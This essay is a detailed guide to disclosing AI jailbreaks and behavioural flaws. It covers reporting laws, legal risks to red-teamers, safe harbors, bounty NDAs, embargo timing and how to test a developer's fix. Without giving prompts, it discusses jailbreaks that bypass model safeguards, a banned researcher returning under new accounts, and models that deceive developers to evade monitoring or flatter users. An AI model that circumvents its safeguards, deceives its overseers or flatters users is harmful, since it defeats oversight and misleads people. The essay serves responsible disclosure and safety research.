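A finder who tells a developer about a flaw usually can't rely on the law to make the developer tell the authorities. The main laws on leading AI models require developers to report certain incidents, but they rarely cover a flaw that hasn't yet led to one.

The EU AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Serious incidents include those that lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or major damage to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for the first report: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for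 serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 days for deaths, and 15 days for other serious harms.

Article 73 of the Act sets a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, with a general deadline of 15 days. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so anyone who finds a flaw in one should check the current timetable.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the law's definition of an incident requires actual harm, such as an injury caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls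 or monitoring. Such deception can count even if nobody is hurt, provided that it clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter limit of 72 hours, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

A report of a working jailbreak would not by itself trigger any of these duties. Even the break-ins during Irregular's tests would probably fall outside California's definition, since there is no sign that they injured anyone. The Record found that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators. Under these laws, incident reports go to officials, not to the public, so a developer can comply fully without warning its users.

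SB 53 helps outsiders by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. But if a flaw hasn't caused an incident, a finder who wants the authorities to know about it will have to approach them directly.

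## Getting legal protection without agreeing to lasting silence

A finder who reports a jailbreak usually also admits to breaking the developer's rules. Leading AI companies forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, even for research, so the company may use the report to identify the finder's account and close it. Some companies promise not to punish good-faith researchers, but the promise may depend on the researcher keeping quiet until the company agrees to publication. A finder who accepts such terms without checking them may replace a 30-day embargo with an indefinite one.

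### What a researcher risks

The most likely penalty is an account ban. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public interest research. They withhold most details to protect the researchers' identities, but one case is public. The artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney, an image generator, had what Southen and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned Southen repeatedly, without warning, and kept the subscription fees.

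A ban can hurt a researcher far more than the loss of fees, because the same account may be essential to their other work. People who test a downloadable model on their own computer avoid this risk, which is one reason so much research used Meta's Llama models.

Terms of service are also a contract, so a company can sue a user who breaks them. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and that cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

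Two US laws add to the worry. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, allows criminal charges and private lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Software is copyrighted too, and researchers feared that a model's safeguards might count as a lock.

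Longpre and colleagues describe account suspensions as reprisals against AI researchers, but they don't describe any lawsuits against them. Their closest example is OpenAI's defense against a copyright claim by The New York Times, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Their evidence comes partly from informal talks among people who had chosen to do this kind of research, so it leaves out anyone who had already been deterred by fear.

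Someone who notices a behavioral flaw in ordinary use faces much less risk. A user who posts a screenshot of a chatbot praising a terrible idea probably hasn't broken any rule. Measuring how often the chatbot does this is riskier, because it can take thousands of automated questions and the developer may limit how many a user can send. Testing whether a chatbot produces hate speech means asking for content that the usage policy forbids.

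### When testing could be a crime

In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort money from a system's owner doesn't qualify, even if the person calls it research.

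Existing legal protections for research into "security flaws" may not cover some AI testing. For example, a researcher who checks whether a chatbot encourages delusions isn't looking for a security flaw in the usual sense. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* gives other examples, including tests for discrimination, inaccuracy and fake intimate images.

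For criminal charges, though, the gap is probably smaller than the definition suggests. Under the same policy, violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify federal charges. Prosecutors are told to focus on people who had no authorization at all, or who knowingly entered a part of the system closed to them, such as other users' email. A researcher who types questions into their own account fits neither description. Their legal position would be less certain if their test exposed another user's data, or if they came back under a new name after a ban.

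The policy also binds only federal prosecutors. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that it does not affect private lawsuits under the CFAA or state computer-crime laws. A developer could sue over research that the department would not prosecute.

By late 2024 the department had announced it was exploring protections for people who disclose AI flaws. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other organizations, had pressed it to explain how the 2022 policy applied to AI. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* indicates that the department had issued no further guidance by January 2026.

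### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers which activities to exempt from section 1201. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, asked the Office to include research into other harmful outputs. In its *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation*, the Office called the research valuable but recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, refused it.

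The reasoning was better for researchers than the result. The Office concluded that section 1201 probably didn't forbid the research in the first place. It considered the three barriers that researchers had described:

- **Accounts.** A login system is a real lock, but someone who signs in with valid details hasn't broken it, even if they opened the account after a ban.
- **Limits on use.** A cap on how fast a user can send questions doesn't control access to a copyrighted work in the way the law requires.
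- **Safeguards.** Filters and safety training let through an almost endless variety of prompts, so they don't effectively control access either. The system also seems to process a jailbreak prompt like any other.

The Office found that the real obstacle was companies' control over their own platforms and enforcement of their own terms, which an exemption from copyright law couldn't change. Granting an exemption might even do harm by implying that the research had been illegal without it.

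The Office also looked for evidence that fear of section 1201 had stopped anyone, and found no specific example. One team had cut short its tests of Baidu's chatbot because accounts were suspended, but it didn't blame copyright law. After Southen was banned, he opened two more accounts and finished the project.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed on one point. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden system prompt would count as breaking a digital lock. The Office replied that this was unlikely on the evidence it had. A court could still side with NTIA, because the Office was advising on an exemption, not deciding a lawsuit.

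The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose writers had worked on the Hacking Policy Council's campaign, calls the outcome a partial win. A researcher threatened with legal action under section 1201 for using a jailbreak prompt can now cite the Office's analysis in reply. But breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security is probably still illegal, and the analysis doesn't cover the CFAA.

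The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets out a plan, announced on October 28, to renew every existing exemption until October 2030 except the one for medical devices. Gayed's investment newsletter article, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (2026), reports that the renewals include the exemption for good-faith security research. It also describes several of the ten classes now open for comment, including captioning, smart televisions and video games. None of those it describes concerns AI safety research, but the list is incomplete. The deadline for new petitions passed in August, so if nobody filed one for AI research, the Office may not revisit its 2024 analysis for several years.

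### The safe-harbor proposal of 2024

Because the main threat comes from the companies, Longpre and colleagues asked them for two voluntary promises. A legal safe harbor would commit them not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow established disclosure rules. A technical safe harbor would protect those researchers' accounts. Both would cover every kind of flaw, including any output the company's usage policy forbids.

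A legal safe harbor gives researchers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question in 2024, so either could have withdrawn its protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked. Longpre and colleagues propose judging good faith by what the researcher did, which the researcher could defend in court. But no company can promise immunity from criminal law, and in some places it is a crime to generate certain images for any purpose.

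The technical part of the proposal has two options. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access, and would then be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Or companies could keep control of access but commit to an appeals process with published criteria, deadlines and reasons, ideally with independent reviewers.

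The proposal came with a review of seven developers' policies, which found partial protection at best:

| Developer | Safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for penalties | Allows appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | Yes | No | Partial |
| Google | No | No | Partial | No |
| Anthropic | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Partial | Partial |
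| Meta | Partial | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | Partial |
| Cohere | Partial | No | No | No |

Google's entry is debatable because Longpre and colleagues list Google elsewhere in the paper among companies with safe harbors for security research. Most existing promises covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account. Their blog post *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* treats OpenAI and Cohere as exceptions. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its models but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, though it left the scope unclear.

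More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. That brief relies on the same review of seven companies, so it isn't independent evidence that nothing had changed. But in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave described a similar problem for jailbreaks, which companies often exclude from their security channels, leaving it unclear whether any safe harbor applies.

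### What HackerOne's framework adds

In January 2026 HackerOne published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any company using its platform can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to waive, "on a limited basis", any terms of service that would interfere with the research. The company also agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith, if the researcher asks.

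HackerOne's definition of good faith closely follows the Justice Department's, but it refers to "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" instead of a security flaw or vulnerability. That seems broad enough to include flattery or bias. The researcher must still try to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to make the system or its users safer.

HackerOne also gives examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition, such as taking sensitive data, copying a model to build a competing product, or withholding findings until the company pays. A finder who sets a publication deadline should therefore never offer to drop it for money. Giving a company 30 days' notice before publishing a flaw is normal disclosure practice, but asking for money not to publish could look like extortion.

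The promise binds only companies that adopt it, and only for their own systems. If a researcher tests a chatbot that a retailer built on another company's model, the retailer's promise doesn't stop the model's developer from suing or closing an account. The statement also doesn't separately rule out account suspensions. The waiver of the terms of service should in principle prevent them, but an automated system might suspend an account before anyone at the company knows about the research.

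HackerOne's statement protects research "reported to us while this program is active", so a finder who publishes without ever telling the developer gets no protection. But the statement doesn't require private notice before publication. Unless the company adds stricter terms, someone who publishes a behavioral flaw immediately and reports it the same day could arguably still qualify.

### What the NDAs forbid

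Researchers who find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons face much stricter terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for such reports through bounty programs, but researchers must first be accepted and sign an NDA. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and Anthropic's applies even to jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

Anthropic's later program for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable 5 is far more open. The comparison below draws on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account.

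| | OpenAI's weapons bounty | Anthropic's weapons bounty | Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with consent | Only with consent, even after a fix | Allowed once timing is coordinated |
| Telling other affected developers | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Payment | Yes | Yes | No |

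Confidentiality is easier to defend when a bounty program covers unreleased systems. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic invited researchers to attack filters that it hadn't yet released. Because nobody was relying on those filters and Anthropic had given participants access that other people didn't have, an NDA lasting until release would have done the public almost no harm. That reasoning doesn't justify keeping quiet about a flaw in a model that millions of people already use, and certainly not after the flaw is fixed.

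Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that the NDAs guard against a real danger, since someone could publish a weapons jailbreak before the company has time to block it. They object that the terms also suppress facts that wouldn't help an attacker, such as how many universal jailbreaks a model has had and how long the developer took to fix them. An outside finder needs the company's consent even to credit it publicly for blocking a jailbreak in three days, and a company that takes a year can hide the delay by refusing consent.

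The uncertainty about warning other developers is more dangerous, because an NDA with one company could stop the finder from telling other companies whose models have the same flaw. The first company could pass on the warning itself, but the finder may be unable to check that it did.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA. It would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret permanently, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. It would also let them tell governments and other affected developers from the start. These terms would preserve nearly all the safety benefit of the current NDAs, because an attacker needs the prompt and gains little from knowing that a jailbreak once existed.

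Strict terms may also drive away the people these programs need. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Users of the forum Hacker News objected similarly to OpenAI's bounty for biological risks in GPT-5.5, and one called the NDA "a lot to ask". Forum comments can't show how many capable researchers stay away, but researchers who stay away have few safe alternatives, since the other routes are a general email address or a public post.

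Anthropic has argued that a lack of well-paid, legitimate channels could tempt someone to sell a jailbreak on the black market. Yet the Fable 5 program, which has the best disclosure terms of the three, pays nothing. A researcher who needs the money has to agree to silence, although a company could pay a bounty without making the silence permanent.

### Whether consent amounts to a veto

A company can control publication without an NDA by offering safe harbor only to researchers who get its consent before publishing. In its bug bounty policy for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it also asks them not to reveal a vulnerability, or even that it exists, until they have Anthropic's written confirmation. Its separate vulnerability disclosure policy, posted on HackerOne, has a similar condition.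 Both policies let researchers report similar flaws to other companies.

Neither condition gives a date by which Anthropic must reply. Suppose a finder reports a flaw on March 1 and plans to publish on March 31. If Anthropic asks for more time on March 30, or never replies, the finder can comply only by waiting. The deadline then puts no pressure on Anthropic, because missing it has no consequence. The finder can't even announce that the flaw exists while keeping the method private.

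This condition is weaker than a true veto. A finder who breaks an NDA gives the company a new legal claim, while one who ignores a safe harbor's conditions mainly loses its protection. How much that matters depends on the person. For someone who used ordinary prompts on their own account, the Justice Department's policy and the Copyright Office's analysis make criminal charges and a section 1201 claim unlikely, but they could still lose their account or face a contract claim. A tenured professor with a university's lawyers might accept that risk, but a graduate student whose thesis depends on the model probably couldn't, so in practice the condition works as a veto over the researchers with the most to lose.

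The cyber jailbreak program may have the same weakness. It permits publication once the finder has coordinated the timing with Anthropic, but that leaves open what happens if the two can't agree. Anthropic could resolve this by setting a date after which the finder may publish without losing protection.

Other companies could do the same. Consent to publish might become automatic after 30 days for a jailbreak that a filter can block, or 60 days for a harder repair, unless the developer shows that it is making progress and the finder agrees to wait. The company could still forbid publication of a working weapons prompt while it remained dangerous. The Hacking Policy Council has suggested applying software security customs to harmful model behavior, so that developers get time to fix a flaw before publication and do not retaliate against good-faith finders. Transluce puts some pressure on developers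 by reserving the right to give no notice to those that retaliate.

Behavioral flaws shouldn't need a consent period, and someone who finds one through ordinary use may not need a safe harbor. They can check whether they broke any rule before giving up the right to publish in exchange for legal protection.

### The developers' case

Developers have good reason to be careful about these promises. Someone trying to get help with a weapon can claim to be a researcher, and the two look much the same to the company because both send forbidden requests and try to get around refusals. If a company stopped enforcing its rules against anyone who claimed to be doing research, the rules would be close to useless.

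Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, judged afterward. A company could still sue or ban anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules. This is a convincing answer for lawsuits, which always come after the event, because a would-be attacker gains nothing from a promise that no longer applies once the facts are known.

The reply is weaker for account bans. A ban can stop someone halfway through a series of dangerous requests, while a judgment made a month later can't take back instructions the model has already given. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling researchers from malicious users is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbor. Advance approval by a university would help, but it favors people who already belong to an institution, and a company might refuse to work with institutions that criticize it.

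A reasonable compromise would let developers suspend any account immediately but require a person to review an appeal within a few days. The researcher would lose some time, but developers could still interrupt an attack. Developers could also require advance approval for tests involving weapons, since a single mistake could do so much harm. Tests for flattery or bias are far less dangerous and shouldn't need approval.

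Cost is another objection. The Copyright Office worried that letting people test systems against the owner's wishes could impose real costs on companies that run expensive models, and might make it harder for them to offer free or cheap services. A safe harbor could limit how many questions a researcher may send and still protect most research, although measuring a rare flaw might require a higher limit.

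### How fear of lawsuits can discourage records

Developers have legal worries too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some may leave reports unanswered partly because a record of the reports could be used in court. If a company acknowledges a weapons jailbreak in March and someone uses it in an attack in June, the victims' lawyers can show that the company had known for three months.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers worry about liability, citing OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI cares about being sued, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report for that reason, because an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

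Ignoring a report is also legally risky. The finder still has a dated copy, and a jury might think worse of a company that ignored a detailed warning than of one that logged it and started working on the problem. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to fix dangerous flaws as well as a reason not to write them down. A company is probably most tempted to stay silent when it expects nobody else to see the report. A finder can reduce that temptation by keeping dated copies and sending the report through a coordinator that makes its own record.

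Lawmakers could also pass a law so that recording or sharing a report could not by itself be used against a company in court, though the company would still be fully liable if it failed to act on what it learned. One model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gave organizations broad protection from liability when they shared information for cybersecurity purposes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that it is unclear whether comparable protection exists for other kinds of AI flaws.

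## Running the embargo, checking the fix and publishing

A finder can prevent many disputes by stating the embargo terms in the first message to the developer. The terms include the publication date, what would count as a fix, and which events would lead the finder to publish sooner.

### The first notice

The notice should let an engineer reproduce the flaw without writing back for details. It should include the model and version, whether the finder used the app or the programming interface (API), the test dates, some working examples and how often each one worked. It should also name the other models the finder tried and everyone else who has received the report.

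People who handle flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that a finder's planned publication date is critical for deciding which reports to deal with first. Yet in their survey of 12 reporting systems, only CERT/CC and Google ask for it. The finder should therefore put the date in the report's opening lines, whether or not the form has a space for it.

The notice doesn't have to include the most dangerous answers. Barton-Cooper sent xAI redacted evidence of chemical weapon guidance, and xAI could have run the prompt itself to see the rest. If a model produces child sexual abuse material, the finder shouldn't save or send any of it. FLARE-AI asks about such material in its first step and, if there is any, directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead of passing on the report.

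A person at the company should reply within a few working days. An automated receipt doesn't count, because it doesn't show that anyone has read the report. A week is a generous limit for a large developer, since OpenAI took at most five days to block the prompts Dropbox reported. If nobody has replied by then, the finder can try another channel, and bring in a coordinator on day 15 if there is still no reply. The embargo should run from the day of the first notice, so that a developer can't postpone the deadline by not answering.

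### When to allow more time

Transluce's conditions for extending the embargo past 60 days include a good-faith effort by the developer, which is easier to judge from evidence than from the tone of its messages. A developer that deserves more time can usually name who is working on the fix, describe the change, share early test results and give a release date.

Google's Project Zero used to have a stricter rule. A vendor that missed the 90-day deadline could get up to 14 more days only if it would release a patch in that time, according to Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. Project Zero reports that vendors used this grace period for 238 of 1,927 vulnerabilities between February 2015 and July 2025.

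Project Zero abolished its grace period on November 13, 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would publish each vulnerability 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, fixed or not. The wait drops to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. AI helps attackers find the same flaws, and it lets the team find several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, so the team can no longer negotiate over each one.

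Someone with a single jailbreak to report has time to negotiate, so one extension of up to 14 days, tied to a release date, still seems reasonable. But individual finders should copy one feature of the new policy, which no longer ties the publication date to whether the flaw is fixed. Project Zero often had to exchange several messages with a vendor just to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. With a jailbreak, that argument could go on for months, because a filter may stop some versions of a prompt and miss others. If the publication date is set in advance, the developer gains no extra time by insisting that a partial fix is complete.

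Silvanovich also rejects severity as a basis for the timetable, because severity affects how much damage attackers can do but not how likely they are to find the flaw. This is a good argument about when to publish, but for AI models, severity should still affect how much the finder publishes, since a prompt can be a complete attack.

### When to publish early

Active exploitation is the clearest reason to shorten an embargo. Project Zero's usual deadline in such cases has been 7 days. If a jailbreak is being actively exploited, the finder should warn other affected developers immediately and announce the flaw within days, but keep the prompt private.

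A leak can also end an embargo. Press reports and speculation ended the 2018 embargo on Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, six days early (Space Rogue, 2026, *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*). Once a jailbreak method is circulating, the finder can describe the flaw and the developer's response without reposting the prompt. A rumor that a jailbreak exists is less serious than a leak of the method, and the finder should avoid confirming details.

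Space Rogue, who has supported full disclosure for decades, also accepts publishing early when a vendor deliberately conceals a dangerous flaw or when the agreement has become harmful to users. Wanting to publish before competitors is not a good reason. During the PHP embargo, the security company Chainguard released software containing the fixes more than six hours before the agreed time, so attackers could study the fixes while most websites were still waiting for them. Space Rogue advises people who dislike an embargo's terms to refuse them at the start and negotiate others.

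If a developer retaliates by threatening to sue the finder or closing their account, the finder has little reason to keep to the developer's timetable and can announce the flaw and the retaliation immediately. But the retaliation doesn't make a weapons prompt any safer to release, so the method should stay private.

### Announcing a flaw before describing it

A finder can publish in stages, first announcing that a flaw exists and giving the details later or not at all. Project Zero has tried this since July 2025. About a week after reporting a vulnerability, it publishes the vendor's name, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details.

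The main purpose of an early notice is to help companies that build other firms' software into their own products. Willis explains that a chip maker may have a fix ready long before phone makers pass it on to their customers. With an early notice, the phone makers know to ask about the fix.

Ordinary users get much less from the notice, because it doesn't tell them how serious the flaw is or what to do about it. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on vendors but warned that notices without a severity rating could cause unnecessary panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

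Attackers don't learn much either, since everyone knows that complex software contains vulnerabilities. Small open-source projects may be an exception. A commenter in *Project Zero* (2025), an online discussion of the trial, noted that such a project might make only a handful of security-related changes in 90 days. An attacker who knew that a fix was coming could quickly find it among those changes and try to exploit the flaw before users updated.

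Project Zero's public lists for the trial, *Reporting Transparency 2025* and *Reporting Transparency*, allow a rough comparison. The table leaves out reports that had not reached day 90 by November 3, 2026.

| Period | Reports | Fixed within 90 days | Not fixed within 90 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the trial, from February 2015 | 1,927 | 1,629 | 15% |
| Trial, reports from 2025 | 38 | 24 | 37% |
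| Trial, reports from 2026 | 46 | 37 | 20% |

These figures give no sign that early notices speed up fixes. They don't rule it out either, because Project Zero tested different products in each period, and some kinds of product take longer to fix. The trial's main goal was to get fixes onto users' devices sooner, but for 46 of the 57 fixed vulnerabilities in the 2026 list, Project Zero doesn't know when the first device was protected.

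The lists do work as a public record of delay. Of the six overdue vulnerabilities in November 2026, five were in Google's own Android or Pixel products, and two of those had been open for 231 days. This partly answers Schneier's complaint about bias, because the list embarrasses Google most.

For a hosted model, an early notice would be useful mainly as this kind of record, because a developer couldn't quietly ignore a report. A notice about Barton-Cooper's jailbreak would have made xAI's silence visible in the autumn of 2025 instead of the following August. Willis acknowledged that if a vendor has no other companies downstream, a notice may just bring it unwelcome attention. Some businesses do build products on other companies' models, though, and a notice would let them watch for misuse or add their own filter.

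Attackers would learn little from the notice, since the UK AI Security Institute has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested. But the notice shouldn't mention the technique or the type of harm. If it announced a "chemical weapons jailbreak", people who want such a weapon would learn which model to try. A severity grade would be safer and would reduce the risk of panic that worried Schneier.

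False notices are another danger, because outsiders can't check a claim with no details. A coordinator that had seen the evidence could publish the list, which would also make an unknown finder's notice more credible. For most behavioral flaws, the finder can publish the finding instead of a notice.

### What to leave out

The final publication should also leave out dangerous answers, such as weapons instructions, which can do harm however the reader came across them. It should leave out the full prompt too, since that can let anyone get more of these answers. The finder should remove personal data, which matters most for a flaw like ChatGPT's leak of training data.

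Google Project Zero argues that publishing sample attack code helps defenders detect attacks and decide which patches to install first. That argument doesn't apply to publishing a ready-to-use jailbreak prompt.

If the finder withholds the prompt, other researchers can't check the finding. The finder can let a trusted outside expert reproduce it and publish that expert's conclusion. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short code computed from the text that reveals nothing useful about it. If the finder later has to prove what they reported, they can show the prompt to a judge or reviewer, who can confirm that it produces the same code.

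The finder should also withhold some test cases from the developer. Transluce reserves the right to withhold some attack prompts so that it can check whether a developer has fixed the broader problem. If the developer has seen every example, testing with those examples can't show whether it fixed that problem or only blocked certain phrases.

### Testing the fix

Suppose a finder has 60 variations on a jailbreak, sends 20 of them, chosen at random, to the developer, and holds back the other 40. When the developer announces a fix, the finder tries the 20 reported prompts and 20 of the held-back ones. If none of the reported prompts works but nine of the held-back ones do, the fix doesn't work reliably beyond the examples the developer saw.

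If none of the 20 held-back prompts works, the finder can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of similar prompts still work. To bring that figure below 5%, about 60 prompts would all have to fail. Even then, the result covers only variations like the ones the finder wrote, and a determined attacker would try something else. The test should also include harmless requests, because a filter can pass by blocking too much.

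The finder should save the last 20 prompts to test the developer's next model. Once someone sends a prompt to a hosted model, the developer has a record of it and could train a filter on it. This includes prompts the finder tried before reporting, so it helps to write a few new ones after the fix.

Behavioral flaws need larger tests because the finder is comparing rates. Suppose a model flattered users in 30% of 200 test conversations before a change and in 24% of another 200 afterward. That difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 conversations each time, the same difference would probably reflect a real but modest improvement.

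The finder also has to repeat the test on every available version of the model, everywhere people can use it. A developer may fix its app by rewriting the system prompt, but businesses that use the API often write their own system prompts and would not get the change. Older versions may remain available through the API, and other companies may host copies, as Microsoft did with GPT-3.5.

A developer can change a hosted model at any time, so the finder should test when the developer announces the fix, again just before publication, and again when the next model comes out. Each result should include the date and, if the developer reveals it, the exact version.

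### Signs that an embargo is hiding a problem

Each of the signs below has an innocent explanation, so a slow developer isn't necessarily concealing anything. But each sign still justifies a response, whatever the developer's motives.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody replies | The report went to the wrong team | Try a second channel, then a coordinator, and publish the dates of every attempt |
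| The developer keeps asking for more time | The repair is harder than expected | Allow one extension tied to a release date, then publish on time |
| The developer calls the flaw minor but won't explain its grading | Experts can disagree | Ask for the criteria, get an outside opinion and publish both grades |
| The fix blocks only the reported examples | It is the first step of a larger repair | Add the failures to the original report and keep the original deadline |
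| The next model has the same flaw | New training undid the repair | Announce that the flaw has returned, and keep any new embargo short |

The response to partial fixes comes from a rule Project Zero adopted in 2020. According to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, the team records an incomplete fix in the original report instead of filing a new one. If each failed fix started a new embargo, a developer could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by making repeated small changes.

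Disputes over severity are easier to settle when the developer publishes its criteria. Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. It scores how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers could obtain it. The sum of the scores determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

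On this scale, a jailbreak scores zero for how easily attackers could obtain it if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it is already public. The same jailbreak can therefore get a lower grade because its finder kept it secret. The lower grade makes sense as a measure of current danger, but a developer could use it as an excuse to delay the fix, so the finder should ask what the grade would be if the method leaked.

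The draft also allows Anthropic to raise a grade when it has no near-term way to block the jailbreak. Under this approach, a developer couldn't easily argue that a flaw was both very hard to fix and too minor to worry about. For developers that grade in private, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeal to an independent expert. Only the company's leaders could overrule the expert, and the company would have to publish how many times they did so.

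Published totals, like those Barton-Cooper and Gleave want from a clearinghouse, can reveal problems that no single finder could see, but only if they include open reports. If a developer fixes four of ten reports in five days each and ignores the other six for a year, it can truthfully claim a median fix time of five days. Finders can also publish the dates of their own reports, as Project Zero does, without waiting for developers to cooperate.

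### A schedule for a universal jailbreak

This schedule assumes a hosted model, a 30-day deadline and a developer that can block the method with a filter. The developer adds the filter on day 17, about as quickly as Anthropic did for Fable 5. The finder hasn't signed an NDA and has checked that an early notice won't make them lose a safe harbor they need.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The finder sends the developer the report and 20 of 60 prompts, and notifies any other developer whose model has the flaw. |
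| 3 | A person at the company has replied. The finder asks whether anyone used the method before the report. |
| 7 | The finder publishes the names of the developer and product, the report date and the deadline. If nobody has replied, they try a second channel. |
| 15 | The finder asks what change the developer plans and when. If there is still no reply, they bring in a coordinator and consider telling a government. |
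| 17 | The developer adds a filter. The finder tests it through the app, the API and any outside hosts. |
| 18 | The finder sends back any failures as part of the original report. |
| 25 | The finder repeats the tests with some new prompts. If the filter still fails, the developer can ask for up to 14 more days by giving a release date. |
| 30 | The finder publishes, unless they have agreed to an extension. |
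| 44 | Any extension ends, and the finder publishes whether or not the filter works. |
| Next model | The finder tests the last 20 prompts and publishes the result. |

If the developer discovers on day 3 that attackers have been using the method, the deadline moves to day 10. If the method leaks, the finder publishes that day. In either case, the finder leaves out the prompt.

After a successful fix, the finder can publish the general kind of harm, the dates, the developer's response, and the share of held-back prompts that worked before the filter was added and after. If the filter still fails on day 44, or if the developer never replied, the finder should say less about the jailbreak and more about the delay. The finder can tell the public that a serious flaw has been open for 44 days without revealing what the model will do when someone exploits it.

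### A schedule for a behavioral flaw with no quick fix

Suppose a chatbot tends to agree with users who describe paranoid beliefs. Every earlier version does the same, so rolling back won't help, and a lasting fix will require new training. Day 0 is the day the finder has a sound measurement of the behavior.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −14 to −1 | The finder runs 1,000 test conversations, checks a sample by hand and sets aside a separate group of conversations for later tests. |
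| 0 | The finder publishes how often the chatbot agreed, how they measured it and what users can do. They send the developer the same report with more examples. |
| 1 | The finder submits the report to a public incident database and tells companies whose products use the model. |
| 7 | The finder corrects any errors and adds the developer's reply, if there is one. |
| 30 | The finder repeats the test and publishes the new rate, even if nothing has changed. |
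| 90 | The finder tests again and asks the developer when it expects to finish the new training. |
| Next model | The finder uses the conversations they set aside and publishes the result within a week. |

The finder can show the developer the report a day early to catch factual mistakes, but shouldn't let this turn into an embargo. The warning should be practical. It could advise families not to treat the chatbot's agreement as evidence for a frightening belief, and to involve a doctor if someone seems to be losing touch with reality.

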